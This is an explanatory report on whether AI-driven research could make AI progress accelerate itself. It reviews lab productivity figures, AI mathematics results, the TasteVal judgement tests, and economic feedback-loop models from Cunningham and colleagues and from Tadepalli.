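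Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Even in this optimistic forecast, progress would come from new training methods.

### Most research compute goes to experiments

OpenAI's use of compute also shows how much it relies on research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final training runs took only 10% of the company's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments took the other 90%. Researchers have found similar proportions for OLMo 3, an open family of models, and at Chinese companies, so OpenAI is probably not unusual.

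OpenAI used an estimated nine units of compute on experiments for each unit on a finished model, which is a lot for a company famous for scaling. But "experiments" here includes small tests of new ideas, rehearsals for large runs, failed runs and models that OpenAI never released. Trying 50 mixtures of code and prose counts as experimenting, though few people would call the best mixture a breakthrough. The estimate shows that developers can't just buy more chips and repeat last year's methods, but it gives little indication of how original their research has to be.

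### Shrinking gains on MMLU

Some critics think AI research is yielding less and less. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compares spending on AI research with scores on the MMLU exam. Annual spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain in scores fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi concludes that each improvement requires ever more resources.

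Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses for benchmarks, a model that improves by equal steps from the halfway point would score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Its gains would shrink from 23 points to 3 even though its capability rose by the same amount each time. *Are We Done with MMLU?*, a 2024 review, estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, which puts the test's practical ceiling below 100%. The best models were already scoring above 90% by then.

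Measuring the share of mistakes removed gives a fairer comparison than measuring points gained. Gopher's 60% was 16.1 points above GPT-3's 43.9%, which meant 29% fewer wrong answers. For a model that starts at 88%, a gain of 3.6 points removes 30% of the wrong answers.

Epoch's index, which also covers harder benchmarks, rose by about 15 points in roughly a year, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Each point may not be equally valuable, but steady gains across new tests are hard to reconcile with the idea that progress has run out.

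El Louadi also presents a smooth curve of falling loss from 2012 to 2025 as evidence that AI has never accelerated. He derived that curve from the growth of compute and a scaling law, so it could not have shown a break in the real losses. His point about cost is better, since spending on research has risen steeply and progress might well have slowed if it hadn't. Chipmakers likewise kept improving transistors for half a century by employing ever more researchers.

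### Whether AI needs another big idea

Ilya Sutskever raised a more serious doubt in his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that models do very well on tests but generalise much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and masters every known technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He expects the second to have the better career and thinks today's models resemble the first. Unlike models with fixed weights, people also keep learning at work. Sutskever doesn't expect a hundredfold increase in scale to remove the difference, and his company, Safe Superintelligence, is looking for a method that will.

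Yann LeCun often cites the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. He thinks this is possible because people already understand how objects move and what their own actions will do, and that text conveys this understanding poorly. He proposes a world model that would learn it from video and other sensory data, and use its predictions to plan. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds such systems.

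Pachocki takes the other side, arguing that the many methods in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a huge body of data. Raschka similarly expects further gains from unexciting work, such as deciding how much code to include in the training text. Amodei has said companies regularly find improvements equivalent to about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10. Ten improvements of 1.2 times would multiply to about 6 times, but the overlap Gundlach and colleagues measured suggests the real total would be smaller.

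The pretraining results of 2026 are evidence against the view that larger runs and better recipes had stopped working. They are weaker evidence against Sutskever's view, since he predicted a return to research, and they don't measure how quickly a model learns something new. On that question the evidence still favours the doubters, because models struggled to improve with experience in EBR-bench's board game and wrote poor skill files for themselves.

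Supporters of refinement can reply that a model doesn't have to learn as people do. It could keep good notes, read them all before each task, and get new weights every night. Developers already have early versions of each, such as Cursor's frequent retraining, although that updates a single model for all users.

A simple trial could help to settle whether refinement is enough. A model would work in a firm for three months, with whatever notes and retraining its developer chooses, and then be compared with a fresh copy that has the same documents. If it is enough, the experienced model's lead should grow with each generation of models. If something essential is missing, the fresh copy will do almost as well, however capable both become.

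## Using today's models to do AI research

If refinement is not enough, AI models might still find the missing ideas. AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones. When a company gives a model research to do, it is deploying the model and doing new research at the same time.

A company can use a model for AI research in its own laboratory before anyone outside has access to it, so this source of progress doesn't depend on wide adoption. New research is still necessary, but using models changes who does it and how much it costs.

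*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four kinds of work: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Designing an experiment includes writing its code. Most benchmarks test this kind of software work, so there is much less evidence on how well models choose ideas.

### What models do in the laboratories

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its best model compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was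 about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day worked by a member of its research organisation. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company also had much more compute by August, so the increase can't all be credited to agents. People still direct most of the work. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in.

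METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closer to measuring research results. METR estimated that recent progress was about twice as fast as before. According to a summary by the organisation Globaia, METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Most of the speed-up came from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

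Models do best when someone has already set the goal. Anthropic regularly gives its models the code for training a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of these gains depends on how slow the original code was, so real training runs would not speed up nearly as much.

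Anthropic also asked agents to work out how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

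### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that AI can produce important new knowledge. The blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians had resolved fewer from 1992 to 2025. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

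In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute matters here because it is about where the guiding idea came from, not whether the proof is right.

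The agents had the unusual advantage of being able to write proofs in a language such as Lean, in which a program checks every step, so many failed attempts did little harm. The models did more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

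AI research rarely has such a good checker. Testing a new training method requires training a model, which takes chips and time. The results vary by chance, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Proving a famous theorem also doesn't improve AI models. The mathematics results show that AI can do original work when it can easily check its answers, but they don't show how much it can contribute where checking is slow.

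They also don't show what older models could have achieved through wider use. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss links its groundbreaking mathematical results to a new and much better base model.

### Research with diminishing returns

To estimate how far AI research labour could carry progress, economists start with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. In its usual form, algorithmic efficiency A grows at the yearly rate:

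gA = δ × R^λ / A^β

R is research effort and δ is a constant. A λ below 1 means that people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling research effort less than doubles the growth rate. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises.

If research effort stays constant, efficiency keeps rising, but its growth rate falls because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, effort must keep growing too. The ratio λ/β, known as the return to research, is the percentage growth in efficiency for each 1% of steady growth in effort.

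The table shows what this means when λ and β are both 1. In the first two rows, efficiency initially grows at a rate of 1.1, or threefold a year.

| Research effort | Gain in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows threefold a year | 3-fold | 3-fold | 3-fold | 3-fold | 59,000-fold |
| Stays constant | 2.1-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold | 12-fold |
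| Quadruples once, then stays constant | 5.4-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold | 45-fold |

The last row is closest to a world in which developers keep today's models and use them as researchers, with no growth in staff or chips. The fourfold increase matches Anthropic staff's estimate of how much AI helps them. After ten years, algorithms are nearly four times as efficient as they would have been without that help. But by then they improve by only about 10% a year with or without it, because a fixed model gives a large one-off boost and lasting growth requires research effort that keeps rising.

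### When the loop sustains itself

Research effort could keep rising if developers use each gain in efficiency to build a better model, and the better model does more research. Cunningham and colleagues follow one turn of this loop and find that progress speeds up without outside help if:

return to research × e(R,C) × e(C,A) > 1

As before, e(X,Z) is the percentage by which X rises when Z rises by 1%, and C is capability. e(C,A) measures how much a model improves when its algorithms improve, e(R,C) measures how much a better model adds to research effort, and the return to research measures how much that effort improves algorithms. If the product of these three is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. If it is below 1, the loop adds to progress, but growth still slows unless staff or chips keep increasing.

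Past trends provide estimates of two of the three numbers. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so the return to research is about 1. They also find that a 1% rise in effective compute adds about 0.065 points to Epoch's capabilities index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by at least about 15%, or 1% for every 0.065 points.

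Almost no direct evidence shows how much research effort a point adds, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the average gain is about 9% per point, which puts the product at about 0.56.

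Even this is probably too high as an average for the period. The fourfold figure is likely an overestimate. It also applies only to what staff produce, and research needs compute for experiments too. If staff account for two-thirds of research effort, as in the earlier estimate for OpenAI, the gain falls to about 6% per point.

But the recent rise could be much steeper than the average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

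Even with a product below 1, the loop can speed up progress a lot while staff and chips are growing. At 0.56, the loop would eventually multiply the efficiency growth from added staff and chips by 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. AI can therefore roughly double a developer's pace without bringing the developer close to self-sustaining acceleration.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Keeping the other numbers fixed, it changes as follows:

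| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Anson Ho's best guess was that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would mean that the loop already sustains itself at 9% per point. However, that guess fits poorly with the rest of the calculation. If training compute also grew fourfold a year, the index should rise by about 24 points a year, but Epoch has measured 14. With threefold growth in efficiency instead, the index should rise by about 16.

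### Tadepalli's two conditions

In the Jones model, enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the researcher who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead treats research as a set of tasks that all have to be done.

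AI progress affects research through capability and efficiency. Capability, in Tadepalli's narrower sense, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much of that work AI does per unit of computing used to run models, rather than to train them.

Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the tasks with very little compute, but progress has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips is spread over more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

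Each condition compares a rate of improvement with the growth of research inputs, gR, which Tadepalli puts at 0.86 a year:

efficiency returns = growth in efficiency / gR = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

capability returns = (k × s × growth in time horizon) / ((1 − σ) × gR) ≈ 3.45

Both must be above 1. The capability formula turns METR's time horizon into a share of tasks. Tadepalli fits a curve to the lengths of METR's tasks. The curve's parameter, k = 1.31, implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI still can't do. If people had to do half of all research, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and a second to 8%. Better software accounts for a share s = 0.46 of the horizon's growth, and the horizon grows at 1.93 a year. σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli's value of 0.61 means that tasks are poor substitutes.

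Most of these numbers are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that drew each one from a range of plausible values.

| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which the condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both above 1 | – | – | 49% |

Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which draw on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of acceleration. The more robust result is that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because it has the lower returns in 80% of simulations. Knowing how fast efficiency grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it grows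 fastest.

The weakest step is inferring the share of tasks a model can do from the length of the tasks it can do, because this assumes that a model that can do week-long tasks can also do every shorter task. Deciding which of two research directions to drop may take an experienced scientist an hour, yet it could be one of the last things AI learns to do.

### Why the two papers differ

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop sustains itself now, while AI does only part of the research, and Tadepalli asks what the loop would lead to if recent trends continue until people do only a tiny share of the tasks.

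This distinction explains most of the apparent disagreement. As people do a smaller share of the research, research effort depends more on AI labour, until a 1% gain in efficiency adds nearly 1% to research effort. Progress then accelerates if the return to research is above 1, and both papers estimate that it is very close to 1. The loop could therefore be too weak to accelerate progress today but become strong enough later.

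The papers also rely on different assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues don't need to know how research tasks fit together, but they need to measure how much a better model adds to research, and the only available figures come mostly from staff surveys. Tadepalli replaces that measurement with a theory of tasks and data on past trends. Tadepalli's approach leaves out experimental compute. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only an efficiency gain on that one task, which may understate the AI's importance.

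### Experiments and parallel work

More AI researchers are of limited use if they have to wait for chips to run their experiments. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. The table assumes initial weights in research of two-thirds for labour and one-third for experimental compute. It shows how much research effort rises when AI multiplies labour and compute stays fixed.

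| How labour and compute combine | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate substitutes (elasticity of substitution 1) | 4.6-fold | 22-fold |
| Poor substitutes (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 2.5-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Needed in fixed proportions | no gain | no gain |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out by studying how companies responded to changes in the prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

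Agents working in parallel also duplicate some of each other's work. In the Jones model, if λ is 0.5, doubling the pace of progress takes four times as many researchers. Copies of one model may be especially likely to duplicate work because they tend to have the same ideas.

An experiment by METR suggests that this kind of effort soon runs out of easy gains. It used a public contest in which people try to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. Human contributors' labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. This fits a pattern that Cunningham and a colleague call apple-picking, in which AI quickly finds the improvements within its reach and then gains little from searching longer. However, the agents' curve comes from a single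 run, and a more capable model may find improvements that these agents couldn't.

Some work can't be done in parallel. If each experiment takes a day and depends on the result of the last, a series of 30 takes a month no matter how many agents or chips are available. With more chips, researchers can try more options each day, but they still have to wait for the results before choosing what to try next.

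### Judgement

Better judgement reduces the need for compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiments needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this judgement separately from coding skill. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while the same second model wrote the code in every test. The eight tasks included choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt could use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours.

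Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with its computing time as these experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

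The quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, without accelerating. Models now reach an expert's result much sooner, but they are moving beyond it more slowly. TasteVal's tasks were chosen to give quick, clear scores. The problems were already set, so TasteVal doesn't test another part of research judgement, which is deciding which problems deserve attention.

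Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier.

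The test favours the models because it uses only moments when people went wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better than the researcher's only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model would have the better idea a little over 40% of the time, which would make it a useful adviser but a poor replacement for the researcher.

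Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even without good judgement, because setting the direction is only a few per cent of the work. By Amdahl's law, if people had to do 5% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research would go 20 times as fast. But experiments take time, and faster work creates more for people to check. Anthropic has found that its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Automatic review helps with some of this checking, and a test on past code found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind incidents on Anthropic's website.

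Forecasts depend heavily on whether judgement keeps improving. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent trend into the AI Futures Model, the chance of runaway progress from better judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%. The 88% estimate assumes that skill on eight short tasks carries over to leading laboratories and that the trend, which is less than a year old, continues.

### Checkable tasks and incremental research

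AI may speed up some parts of AI research much more than others. A program can easily measure whether code runs faster, but finding out whether a new design is better may take months and a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect such differences to cause growth spurts.

Suppose two parts of a training process each account for half of its cost, and AI can improve only one. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, so the whole process becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that part can never make the whole process more than twice as efficient, so progress slows until someone improves the other part.

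AI's capabilities could also improve unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The loop can continue even if only the narrow capabilities improve. AI could therefore improve faster and faster at coding, mathematics and optimising algorithms, but slowly at work that is hard to check or has little data. Narrow progress could also spread, however. For example, a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover a way of learning from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

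AI can also affect which projects researchers choose. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes two papers by the economist Joshua Gans, who models AI as a way to fill in the gaps between things people already know. In his analysis, moderately capable AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so researchers favour incremental projects. They turn to more original ones only when AI becomes capable enough.

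Bazzichi and colleagues' own model produces the opposite order. At first, AI helps companies combine ideas from distant fields, which leads to more radical innovations, but it also helps their competitors. Once AI does enough of the work, new products replace old ones so quickly that a breakthrough earns money only briefly, and companies may switch to safer, smaller improvements.

The evidence from other sciences is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of papers published from 1980 to 2025, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but that the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. In biology, by contrast, the protein-structure program AlphaFold2 led researchers to work more on proteins whose structures had been unknown.

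A shift towards incremental work might do little harm at first. Anthropic points out that ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer and compute-optimal training accounted for most of the gain they measured in large models. If AI speeds up only the work between such ideas, progress could be very fast for a while and then slow down because little is left to refine.

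### Adding revenue and data

The conditions so far assume that the number of chips stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues also derive a wider condition, in which better models earn more money and the money pays for chips and data. Progress speeds up by itself if three loops add up to more than 1:

1. Research loop: return to research × e(R,C) × e(C,A)
2. Training loop: e(Y,C) × [e(C,T) + e(C,D)]
3. Experiment loop: return to research × e(C,A) × e(Y,C) × [e(R,E) + e(R,K)]

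Y is revenue, T is training compute, D is data, E is experimental compute, and K is the compute that runs AI researchers. Revenue pays for larger training runs or more data in the training loop, and for research that improves the algorithms in the experiment loop.

The total is roughly 0.9, based on the numbers from earlier in this report. The research loop contributes about 0.56 if a point on the index adds 9% to research effort. Revenue spent on training compute contributes 0.25 if e(Y,C) and e(C,T) are both 0.5. Revenue spent on experiments contributes about 0.08 if experimental compute accounts for a third of research effort. If a point adds only 6% to research effort, the total falls to about 0.7.

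That total leaves out data and the computing for AI researchers. If data alone made up the difference, e(C,D) would have to be between about 0.2 and 0.6. The result is therefore too close to 1 to settle the question, even before allowing for errors in the other numbers. The wider condition also assumes that chips and data grow in step with revenue, which is optimistic while chips are scarce. The revenue loops also work more slowly, because turning money into data centres takes longer than getting a better algorithm into the next training run.

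Several of the terms have never been measured properly:

| Term | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| e(C,T) and e(C,A): effect of compute and algorithms on capability | the best measured, though the two may differ in very large models |
| e(R,C): effect of capability on research effort | almost no direct evidence |
| e(Y,C): effect of capability on revenue | little direct evidence, and investors supply much of developers' budgets |
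| e(C,D): effect of data on capability | no estimate for the wider condition, and few figures on what developers spend |
| e(R,E): effect of experimental compute on research | rough estimates only |
| e(R,K): effect of computing for AI researchers | no public figures on developers' spending |

Companies could fill many of these gaps without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments, data and AI agents, while Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how researchers spend their time. The best evidence would come from giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.
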